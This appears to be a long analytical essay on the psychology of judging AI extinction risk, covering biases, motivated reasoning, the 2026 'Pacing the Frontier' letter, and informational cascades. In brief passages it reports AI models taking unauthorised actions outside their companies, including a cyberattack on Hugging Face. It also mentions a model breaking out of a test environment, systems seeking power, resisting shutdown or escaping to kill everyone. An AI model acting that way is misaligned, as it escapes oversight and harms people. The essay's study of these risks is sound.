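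Researchers also disagree about how people behave in emergencies. In *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013), Drury, Novelli and Stott say it is a myth that survivors are stunned and helpless, because survivors often organise help for one another. They accept that people commonly underestimate danger, but mention an argument that slow reactions to alarms are sensible, since fires are rare and most alarms are false or tests. Michael Lindell, a disaster researcher whom Ripley interviewed, calls initial disbelief the most reasonable reaction for people who have never been in a disaster.

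Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, analysed telephone interviews with survivors and found that those who saw the event as more serious and sought more information took longer to evacuate. This fits poorly with the idea that people delayed mainly because they thought nothing was wrong, since those who saw more danger would then be expected to leave sooner. However, the data are correlational, and people who saw more danger may also have had more to deal with.

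Accident inquiries also concern only disasters that happened, so the warnings they discuss were usually correct, and the people who rightly ignored false alarms don't appear in them. Yudkowsky's own chapter explains why this can mislead, citing a study by Kamin and Rachlinski. When people were given only the information a city had when it decided not to guard against a flood, 76 percent judged precautions unnecessary. In another group, who also learned that a flood had followed, 57 percent judged the city negligent. PauseAI cites the engineer who tried to stop the launch of the Challenger space shuttle in 1986, but Yudkowsky points out that preventing the accident without hindsight would have meant attending to every warning that looked equally severe.

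*Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for a refusal to plan for a disaster that has never happened before. This definition fits AI better, but it is further from what researchers observed in the evacuation studies. If normalcy bias does affect judgements about AI, it should make people worry too little, so it is one of the better candidates for an error that hides the risk. Even then, one would have to know how reliable the warning is before calling someone's disbelief a bias.

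### Scope neglect

Scope neglect means valuing the prevention of a harm almost the same whatever its size. Desvousges and colleagues told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88. The third group offered only 10 percent more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

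Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and base their answer mostly on how that picture makes them feel. Others think that respondents are paying for the satisfaction of having helped, or that they name the amount they would give to the environment in general. If the last explanation is right, the result partly reflects how people answer surveys.

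Yudkowsky lists similar findings for lakes, wilderness areas and human lives. In a study of drinking water, the risk of death rose about 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The size of the effect varies between studies, but enough of them find it that scope neglect is one of the better supported items on these lists.

The effect of scope neglect on views of AI is less clear. If people offer about the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, they may be offering too much for the smaller number or too little for the larger. Critch accepts that insensitivity to scale can make people either overestimate or underestimate a risk, though he thinks underestimates are more dangerous. Scope neglect should also weaken the appeal of AI's largest promised benefits, such as cures for many diseases at once.

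Scope neglect better explains why people give the risk of extinction low priority than why they think it unlikely. It could explain why a voter who puts the chance at 5 percent cares more about the cost of housing, because 8 billion deaths may not feel much worse to them than 8 million, but it can't explain why a researcher puts the chance at 0.1 percent.

### Availability, optimism and exponential growth

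People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call availability. In a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that the errors closely matched how often two newspapers had reported each cause. People who know little also tend to guess near the middle of the range, which is too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. This would explain some of the pattern, but not why the errors followed the news.

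Because nobody remembers a human extinction, the availability heuristic might lead people to underestimate the chance of one. Yudkowsky compares this to research findings about flood plains, where people tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees stop the smaller floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Similarly, years of small, correctable AI failures might lead people to expect every failure to be small and correctable.

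However, most people can easily remember a film about a robot uprising, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the Terminator films as if they were documentaries. The causes of death that people overestimated were also rare. Availability therefore predicts that worry about AI will follow films and headlines, so people could worry too much or too little.

Optimism bias is people's tendency to believe that they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes such as cancer, divorce or a car accident. Critch cites two meta-analyses in support of it, but most people can believe their risk is below average without anyone being wrong. If 10 people in 100 have a 41 percent risk of an illness and the other 90 have a 1 percent risk, the average risk is 5 percent, and those 90 can correctly call themselves safer than average.

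The comparison with peers is also a problem when the risk is extinction, which would spare nobody. Critch's version is more plausible. He suggests that developers may think their own systems are safer than other people's, or may accept that a system could harm some people but not imagine that it could kill the developers too. The first suggestion would be easy to test by asking staff at each AI company to rate the safety of their own models and their competitors'. If most rated their own as safer than average, at least some of them would probably be wrong.

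People are also too optimistic about their plans. Buehler and colleagues asked students near the end of a year-long project when they would submit their theses if everything went as badly as it could. On average, the students submitted seven days after that date. An AI company that expects to finish its safety work before it builds a dangerous system may be making the same mistake. But it may also be too optimistic about how soon it can build the dangerous system, which would leave more time for safety.

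Critch left out the error that may best fit enthusiasm for AI. Finucane and colleagues found that when people read that a technology had greater benefits, they also judged it less risky, although the information had no logical bearing on the risk. Similarly, people who read that a technology was riskier judged it less beneficial. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected more good from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. The effect would make enthusiasts too calm about AI, and could also make people who already dislike it too afraid.

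Poor intuition for exponential growth might lead people to underestimate how soon AI systems will become powerful. Something that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five years. Someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat each year will predict only 16-fold growth. Psychologists have tested this in experiments since the 1970s, and people's forecasts are usually far too low.

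People who take exponential growth seriously can also go badly wrong. In a comment on *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), a reader recalls that in 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used to train AI was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people extrapolated this to training runs costing about a trillion dollars by 2025, and concluded that progress would soon have to stall. The commenter puts the true doubling time at roughly six to ten months. Over five years, computing power would grow about 200,000-fold if it doubled every 3.4 months, but only about 180-fold if it doubled every eight. This mistake made people less worried because it led them to expect an AI winter, but a similar one could lead someone to expect superhuman AI decades too early. Even a correct forecast of how fast AI will improve wouldn't show whether it will be aligned.

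### Death and distance

PauseAI argues that people deny the danger from AI because they can't bear to think about their own deaths. In its view, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people reduce by dismissing the warning or holding more tightly to comforting beliefs.

In a classic experiment behind this idea, some Americans wrote about their own deaths before judging two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. They preferred the patriotic essay's writer more strongly than participants who had not written about death. Many Labs 4, which repeated the experiment in many laboratories, did not find this effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. The project tested only this experiment and not the whole theory, so people may still avoid thinking about death. But the experiment was about patriotism, so even a successful replication would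 have been weak evidence about attitudes to AI. It is also unclear how fear of death would affect those attitudes, since someone afraid of dying might ignore warnings about AI, think about them constantly, or want to build AI faster in the hope that it will cure ageing.

Psychological distance is easier to study because experimenters can try to reduce it. An event is psychologically distant if it seems far away in time or space, unlikely, or likely to happen only to other people. People tend to think about distant events abstractly, which may make them less willing to act. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. The study covered satellite cybersecurity and science funding, not AI. Writing the stories made the risk feel closer by about the same amount on both topics. Compared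 with reading an expert's story, it shifted attitudes strongly on satellite cybersecurity (by 0.54 standard deviations) but weakly on science funding (by 0.16).

Making a danger feel close therefore doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. A vivid story can also make an unlikely danger feel close, so greater concern after reading or writing one doesn't show that people were too calm before.

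Carlsmith describes feeling this distance himself. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but it still felt unreal. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked for a time, how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives". Years later, he tried the new language models and became more frightened, although he had expected models to improve about that fast. He concluded that his feelings had not kept up with his beliefs, and that he had probably been wrong not to worry earlier.

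### A test that needs no outside benchmark

It is hard to show that someone who puts the risk at 1 percent is biased without first showing that the right estimate is higher. Carlsmith's test avoids this problem by comparing a person's current estimate with what they expect to believe later.

The test relies on a rule of probability. If you reason consistently and trust your future judgement, your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Suppose you put the risk at 1 percent, but think there is a one-in-four chance that next year's AI systems will raise your estimate to 20 percent. Even if your estimate would otherwise fall to zero, it should be 5 percent today (0.25 × 20). If it would otherwise stay at 1 percent, it should be 5.75 percent today.

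So the chance that your estimate will ever grow to *x* times its present size can't be more than 1 in *x*. If your estimate is 1 percent, you should see at most a 50 percent chance of it ever reaching 2 percent, and at most a 5 percent chance of it ever reaching 20 percent.

You can still predict which way your estimate will probably move. Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6, then a future model, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. They will probably move up 8 points, but the smaller chance of falling 32 points balances this out.

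Carlsmith applied the test to his own 2021 report. It put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent and the chance that powerful, goal-directed systems would be feasible at 65 percent, which implies a risk of only about 8 percent if such systems arrive. He realised that he would be much more worried than that if he were actually looking at a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. His estimate of catastrophe later rose above 10 percent. By his own rule, he should have thought that rise less than 50 percent likely.

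Very low estimates are especially likely to fail the test. Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, and anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever raising it to 1 percent. People who wait for academic approval can fail the test too. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk below one in a thousand but would raise that estimate above 1 percent if a leading journal such as *Nature* published the argument. If the sceptic sees a 10 percent chance of that happening, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, since anyone at 99.99 percent should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 99 percent.

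But an increase in worry can be both predictable and reasonable. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 percent. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, which will raise your estimate to 10 percent, even though you will probably survive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to be catastrophic may also become more worried as it gets closer. In the boat, though, the missing sign justifies a rise only from 8 percent to 10, and a jump to 50 percent would be justified only if you learned something surprising.

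A more serious objection is that people don't always trust their future judgement, and sometimes they are right not to. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but this is no reason to think it more likely now. Carlsmith accepts this. He generally trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more by then, but a sceptic might expect to be swayed by frightened colleagues or an impressive demonstration. The person who puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a one-in-four chance of later putting it at 20 percent could then reasonably stay at 1 percent. The test shows that these estimates are inconsistent if you trust your later self, but not whether you are too calm now or will be too frightened later.

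It also assumes that people have stable probability estimates. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed to state the probability that a potato will be the next president. They say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then change it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. By the rule, a ten-billionfold increase should almost never happen, but this person has only picked two meaningless small numbers. Thorstad's case is partly like this, because he later called his figure too generous and doubted that estimating the risk makes good methodological sense. The test can't be applied to someone who declines to give a number.

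Some people's worry, including Carlsmith's, also goes up and down from day to day. Grace suggests that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. This may excuse some fluctuation, but another commenter calculated that someone who reasons consistently should see less than a half percent chance of their estimate going from 20 percent to 30 percent and back ten times in a row.

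The rule is hardest to apply to past changes of mind. An estimate may have risen tenfold because of a bias, a real surprise, or a gradual accumulation of evidence, such as more experts coming to agree. When thousands of people become more worried after the same event, they may all be reacting to one surprise. A person who discovers that their old estimate was careless should correct it immediately, or "just say oops", as Carlsmith advises, even if the correction looks inconsistent.

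Researchers could get better evidence by surveying people in advance, asking each person for their current estimate of the risk, how capable they expect AI to be in two years, and how likely they think their estimate is to rise or fall by various amounts in that time. If AI developed about as they had forecast and most of them still became far more worried than they had expected, that would suggest they had not taken their own forecasts seriously. A sceptic who expected to stay at 1 percent and did so would pass this test, though the estimate could still be wrong.

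## The view that interests and reputation suppress concern

Overconfidence and scope neglect should affect a dentist as much as an AI engineer, but the engineer has more to lose by taking the danger from AI seriously. Her salary, her shares and her sense of doing useful work all depend on AI being a good thing, and her colleagues may laugh if she brings up human extinction.

A researcher's interests and reputation might lead her to believe that the risk from AI is small. Or they might not change her belief, but make her keep quiet about it or carry on with work she thinks is dangerous. An anonymous survey can reveal worries that people hide, but not a bias that has already changed what they believe.

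### Motivated reasoning

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade an impartial observer, and they accept that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. What they want to believe affects which memories they recall, which arguments they check, and when they stop looking.

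In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, and it mattered among women only when the article described the risk as serious.

If the same thing happens with AI, researchers will find a respectable reason to set aside the argument for danger rather than reject it out of hand. The reason might be that human-level AI is a century away, and they won't check it as carefully as they would check a reason for alarm. If the reason is later refuted, their opinion should change.

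In a 2020 paper on political reasoning, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected that psychologists often mistake the effect of different prior beliefs for motivated reasoning. In a typical study, researchers show the same evidence to supporters of rival parties and attribute their different reactions to what each group wants to believe, but the two groups also trust different sources.

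Even people with the same prior can reasonably react differently to the same news. Suppose an engineer and an outsider both put the risk from AI at 10 percent, then read that a model has broken out of its test environment. The outsider thinks such a report is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and raises the estimate to 36 percent. The engineer has seen many alarming reports turn out to be faults in the test, thinks this one is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and moves to 14 percent. The engineer's salary played no part in this calculation, although an observer could easily blame it for the smaller increase.

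Kunda's caffeine study deals with this problem better than most, because men who drank a lot of coffee presumably knew as much about its effects as women who did, but had less at stake. A comparable study of AI would be harder. If company engineers were calmer than academics, their pay might have calmed them, or people who found AI frightening might never have applied. Researchers could ask the same people to estimate the risk before they joined a company and again a year later, but by then the job would have given them new information as well as a salary.

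### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio gives a detailed first-hand account in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began his research career in 1986 and for most of it treated AI as pure science. His systems were so far from human abilities that he didn't think about misuse, and he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control. When companies began to use deep learning widely, he thought more about its effects on society, but concentrated on benefits such as drug discovery and harms such as discrimination.

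He then read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course overall, and he had reasons:

- Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.
- The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.
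- Society would gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous.
- Nobody could easily design safeguards for machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. He described this as "somehow looking the other way".

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected its makers had mainly used more computing power and data. He had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap, so he had to reconsider how far away human-level AI was. His estimate fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

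An argument from Geoffrey Hinton added to Bengio's concern. People share knowledge by speaking, at about 39 bits per second, while computers can copy what they have learned to each other many orders of magnitude faster. So a machine that learned only as well as a person would soon know far more than any person. Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

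He thinks that people dismiss such conclusions because they need to believe that their work is good. Money seems to have mattered less in his case, since he had stayed at a university and, according to TIME, higher salaries in industry had never tempted him. He told the magazine that it was like learning you had "been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

The story fits Kunda's account well. Bengio felt comfortable while he had respectable reasons to, and changed his mind within months once the main reason failed. But an unbiased person might have done the same. His career gave him much the same motives in 2023 as in 2019, while the evidence about how fast AI was improving had changed. A better sign of motivated reasoning is that he knew Russell's argument for several years before he looked closely at AI safety. The argument doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives,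 and a danger that might be several decades away was already worth some of his time.

Bengio also wrote the essay after deciding that his earlier calm was a mistake. A colleague who was still calm might give the same four reasons and call them good judgement. Bengio acknowledges that biases may still affect his own thinking, and he asks both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He mentions often thinking about his 20-month-old grandson, which could bias him towards worrying too much.

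### Concern inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", warning of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. This is evidence against the view that a financial stake in AI keeps people from believing in the danger, since employees of AI companies should then be among the least worried.

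A 28 July copy of the list, posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who presumably have more at stake than most of their staff. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an insider named Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if money simply suppressed concern. Senior staff may also know more about unreleased systems or feel freer to talk.

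Only a small minority of staff signed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. The rest may have disagreed, but some may not have seen the letter on its first day, and others may avoid petitions.

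The letter is also weak evidence of how worried the signatories were. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagree with one another. One Anthropic engineer wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while a colleague called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk described earlier, complained that the letter opens by saying a good future "is not guaranteed". He said that engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would not start by saying it could improve people's commutes.

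One clue that some people hide their concern is that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared their managers, online abuse or simply attention. They stayed anonymous even though signing should have taken less courage than signing a protest against OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies endorsed the letter.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that by November many employees privately no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described debates in which some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

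This is roughly what the theory of hidden concern predicts, because people said things anonymously that few would say under their own names. But journalists hear from people who want to talk, and two dozen sources can't show how common a view is among thousands of employees. Mills gives no figure for "many".

### Belief without a change of conduct

The letter and Mills's Axios report make it hard to argue that working for an AI company prevents people from seeing a danger, but they don't show whether people who see it will act differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes the contrast between the two companies' words and actions, and notes that both were also filing to sell shares to the public.

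AI companies may believe their own warnings and still race ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies agree the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both race ahead, 9 percent if only one does, and 2 percent if both slow down. A company that slows down alone gives up much of its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point. It may refuse to do that and still sincerely want both companies to slow down.

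A company can also go ahead because other people bear most of the risk. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger imagines a system with a 99 percent chance of making its owner extremely rich and powerful and a 1 percent chance of escaping and killing everyone. He thinks many people would switch it on. They could understand both probabilities correctly and still do so, risking eight billion other lives.

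But the competitive argument can become an excuse. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that people in the industry want to make a great deal of money and tell themselves that somebody else will build the technology if they don't. He thinks they are wrong to assume that nobody can stop the race, because governments could restrict access to the computer chips it depends on. Anyone who is sincerely willing to slow down if rivals do should support a way to make everyone slow down. The letter asks for that, which counts in the signatories' favour, but a company gives up very little by supporting a system that doesn't yet exist.

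Delays are better evidence because they are more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both companies also had selfish reasons to be careful, since their models had recently taken unauthorised actions outside the companies, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Still, these delays are hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial interests always win.

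Individuals can act on their beliefs too. Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July, and his resignation from Anthropic drew much attention in September. For most signatories, deciding whether to resign was harder than judging whether AI was dangerous, because a worried engineer who leaves may be replaced by one who isn't worried. This argument for staying is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, but it may also be correct.

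### How the subject lost and regained respectability

Long before these companies existed, AI researchers had professional reasons to avoid talking about superhuman machines. In the 1970s and again around 1990, funders cut support after the field failed to deliver what it promised. Krueger argues that after several such cycles of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower problems, such as driving a car. When people outside the field began to warn about extinction, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

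Before 2012, Krueger knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that AI researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that their main reasons were cultural and historical, and that many researchers didn't know the arguments they were dismissing. He adds that no safe experiment can settle whether a system would kill everyone, which makes the question awkward for a field that relies on experiments.

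Some of this caution was reasonable. If people have repeatedly predicted human-level AI too early, the next prediction deserves less trust. But the failed forecasts were about when such machines would arrive, and are little evidence of whether anyone could control one that did. As for science fiction, Bengio points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too.

He also describes how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about what it meant to be cautious. In 1939, Fermi saw a 10 percent chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and thought the conservative thing was to play this down. Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi oversaw the first one three years later. Fermi's approach protects a scientist's reputation, because a false alarm would embarrass him, while most of his colleagues would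 share the error of failing to warn.

The subject became more respectable in 2023. Bengio and Hinton spoke out that spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and the Center for AI Safety's statement followed in May. The change was far from complete. Krueger's essay opens with the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether AI might kill everyone. Three years later, chief scientists of several leading companies signed a letter about losing control of AI.

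### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three. Of the students sitting with the actors, only 10 percent reported it.

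If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act as a student alone, all three would have done nothing in only about 1.6 percent of groups (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of groups, but Latané and Darley observed this in only 38 percent. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a result this low only about once in 20 million tries.

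Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Yudkowsky attributes the students' behaviour to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think few others do. Each student is uneasy but tries to look calm while checking the others, who are also trying to look calm.

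On this account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He argues that there will never be such an alarm for AI, because people can always dispute what an advance means. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the win partly showed that chess needed less intelligence than people had thought.

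Yudkowsky suspects that confident statements about AGI being far away were often a kind of performance. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very distant, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which researchers gave very different dates for two similar events. Their combined forecast put a 50 percent chance on machines being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but the figure for every *occupation* was 121 years. He thinks the researchers had no real forecasts and were influenced by a sense of which answer was socially desirable. One reader offered the less suspicious explanation that the people asked about occupations had first given dates for several easier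 jobs, and may have pushed the last date back to keep their answers consistent.

Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment may slow people's reactions but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and the person sitting with actors still stayed put. She thinks concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people who risk looking silly, and that fear of embarrassment makes this process slower than it should be but doesn't stop it.

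So far, events fit Grace's account better. No single event persuaded everyone that AI was dangerous, but saying so was much easier in 2026 than in 2017. Incidents helped. One Meta engineer who signed the letter called the attack on Hugging Face an undeniable warning sign. Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about what each sign meant. He also allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, so greater openness alone doesn't refute him.

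Several signatories saw the letter as a way to create common knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. A Google engineer wrote that people in China, the United States and the various companies could coordinate once they saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

Grace notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards another explanation of the experiment, that seeing other people relaxed makes a possible danger look harmless. Students who stayed said afterwards that they had doubted it was smoke. If they meant it, the others' calm had removed their fear rather than made them hide it. If the same is true in AI, an anonymous survey could find very little hidden worry even though social pressure had strongly affected what people in the field believed.

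### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, misjudged each other's views. The survey asked them whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results come from 327 active researchers, about 5 percent of those who qualified, who answered in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

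The respondents often misjudged each other's views. On average, they predicted that 47 percent would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. They expected 53 percent to want the field to use more ideas from neighbouring sciences, but 82 percent did.

Respondents were fairly evenly divided on whether AGI should be a significant priority for the field, with 58 percent agreeing. Their predictions were similarly divided, so there was no such gap on this question. Thirty-six percent thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected only that the comparison with nuclear war was too extreme.

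This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AGI, though not very strong. As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, people who don't know what their peers think may guess near 50 percent. Someone who did that for every statement would be nearly right about AGI and more than 30 points off about both bigger models and neighbouring sciences, which is close to the pattern in the survey. The respondents may have known that opinion on AGI was divided, or they may have guessed near 50 percent because they didn't know.

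The survey also shows that people can work in the field and still be concerned about AI. Of the respondents, 23 percent thought both that the field's future impact would be good and that an AI catastrophe was plausible. A repeat in 2026 would be useful, especially with added questions about how worried respondents are and how worried they think their colleagues are.

### How a false consensus can form

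People can reach a false consensus even if nobody is biased or afraid of embarrassment. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens when people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, a process the economists called an informational cascade.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a risk is real, starting from even odds. Each has a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time, and can see what earlier researchers decided but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own piece.

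Ana's evidence suggests that there is no risk, so she dismisses the risk. Ben's evidence suggests the same, so he dismisses it too. Chloe's evidence suggests that the risk is real, but she can infer that Ana and Ben both had evidence against it. Her evidence cancels out one of their two pieces. The remaining piece leaves a 70 percent chance that there is no risk, so Chloe rationally dismisses it.

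The next researcher, Dev, learns nothing from Chloe's decision, because she would have dismissed the risk whatever her evidence was. He is therefore in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. A hundred researchers may now agree on the basis of only two pieces of evidence.

If the risk is real, the first two researchers have a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of both being wrong and a 49 percent chance of both being right. In the remaining 42 percent of cases they disagree, and the next two effectively start again. The cascade that eventually forms will therefore be wrong about 16 percent of the time (9 times in 58). If 101 researchers shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

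Fear for one's reputation makes this worse if people overlook it. Suppose half of the researchers whose evidence is worrying dismiss the risk anyway to protect their careers. Each researcher then has a 65 percent chance of dismissing the risk if it is real and an 85 percent chance if it isn't, so a dismissal is much weaker evidence. If Chloe knows this, she should still think the risk is probably real after two dismissals (about 58 percent), and it would take four to outweigh her own evidence. If she wrongly assumes that everyone is being candid, she will dismiss the risk after the first two.

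Krueger's early assumption that experts must have good reasons is an inference that can start a cascade. His story doesn't show that the whole field was in a cascade, since researchers read each other's arguments as well as their conclusions. A few people with independent evidence can also overturn a cascade. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their agreement is more informative than if one had persuaded the other, but it wasn't fully independent, because they were reacting to the same few AI systems.

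### When deferring to colleagues makes sense

Nobody has time to check every warning, and colleagues usually know things that an individual doesn't. Even in the cascade example, researchers who join a cascade are right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who rely only on their own evidence. It was reasonable for Chloe to follow Ana and Ben, but the people after her were worse off because they never learned what her evidence was. She could have helped them by saying, "I think they're probably right, but my own evidence points the other way."

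One would therefore have to know whom a researcher was deferring to, and what those people had checked, before calling the deference a bias. Deferring to colleagues who have studied AI safety is more reasonable than deferring to machine translation researchers who have never thought about it. The same goes for worried people who defer to other worried people.

People can now gain salary and prestige from worrying about AI risk as well as from being calm about it. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include OpenAI's head of safety, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Meta's director of alignment and risk. Their jobs would matter less if the risk turned out to be small. If a sceptic's salary is a reason to distrust the sceptic, their salaries are a reason to distrust them too, but this doesn't show that either side is wrong.

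What people say is more informative when it goes against their interests. Nicholas Joseph leads the team at Anthropic that trains the base models behind Claude. In supporting the letter, he wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI abilities might be dangerous for society. His statement deserves more weight than the same statement from someone whose job is to study the danger, but less than if Anthropic had opposed the letter. A safety researcher's conclusion that the danger was small would deserve extra weight for the same reason.

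## The view that doubt is reasonable

Many sceptics think that doubts about AI risk are reasonable. If they are right, there is no need to explain those doubts by salaries, embarrassment or errors of judgement. Some argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, which would justify the gap in belief. Others argue that the risk deserves little attention or money even if it is real, which would justify only the gaps in priority and action.

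### Convincing arguments for false conclusions

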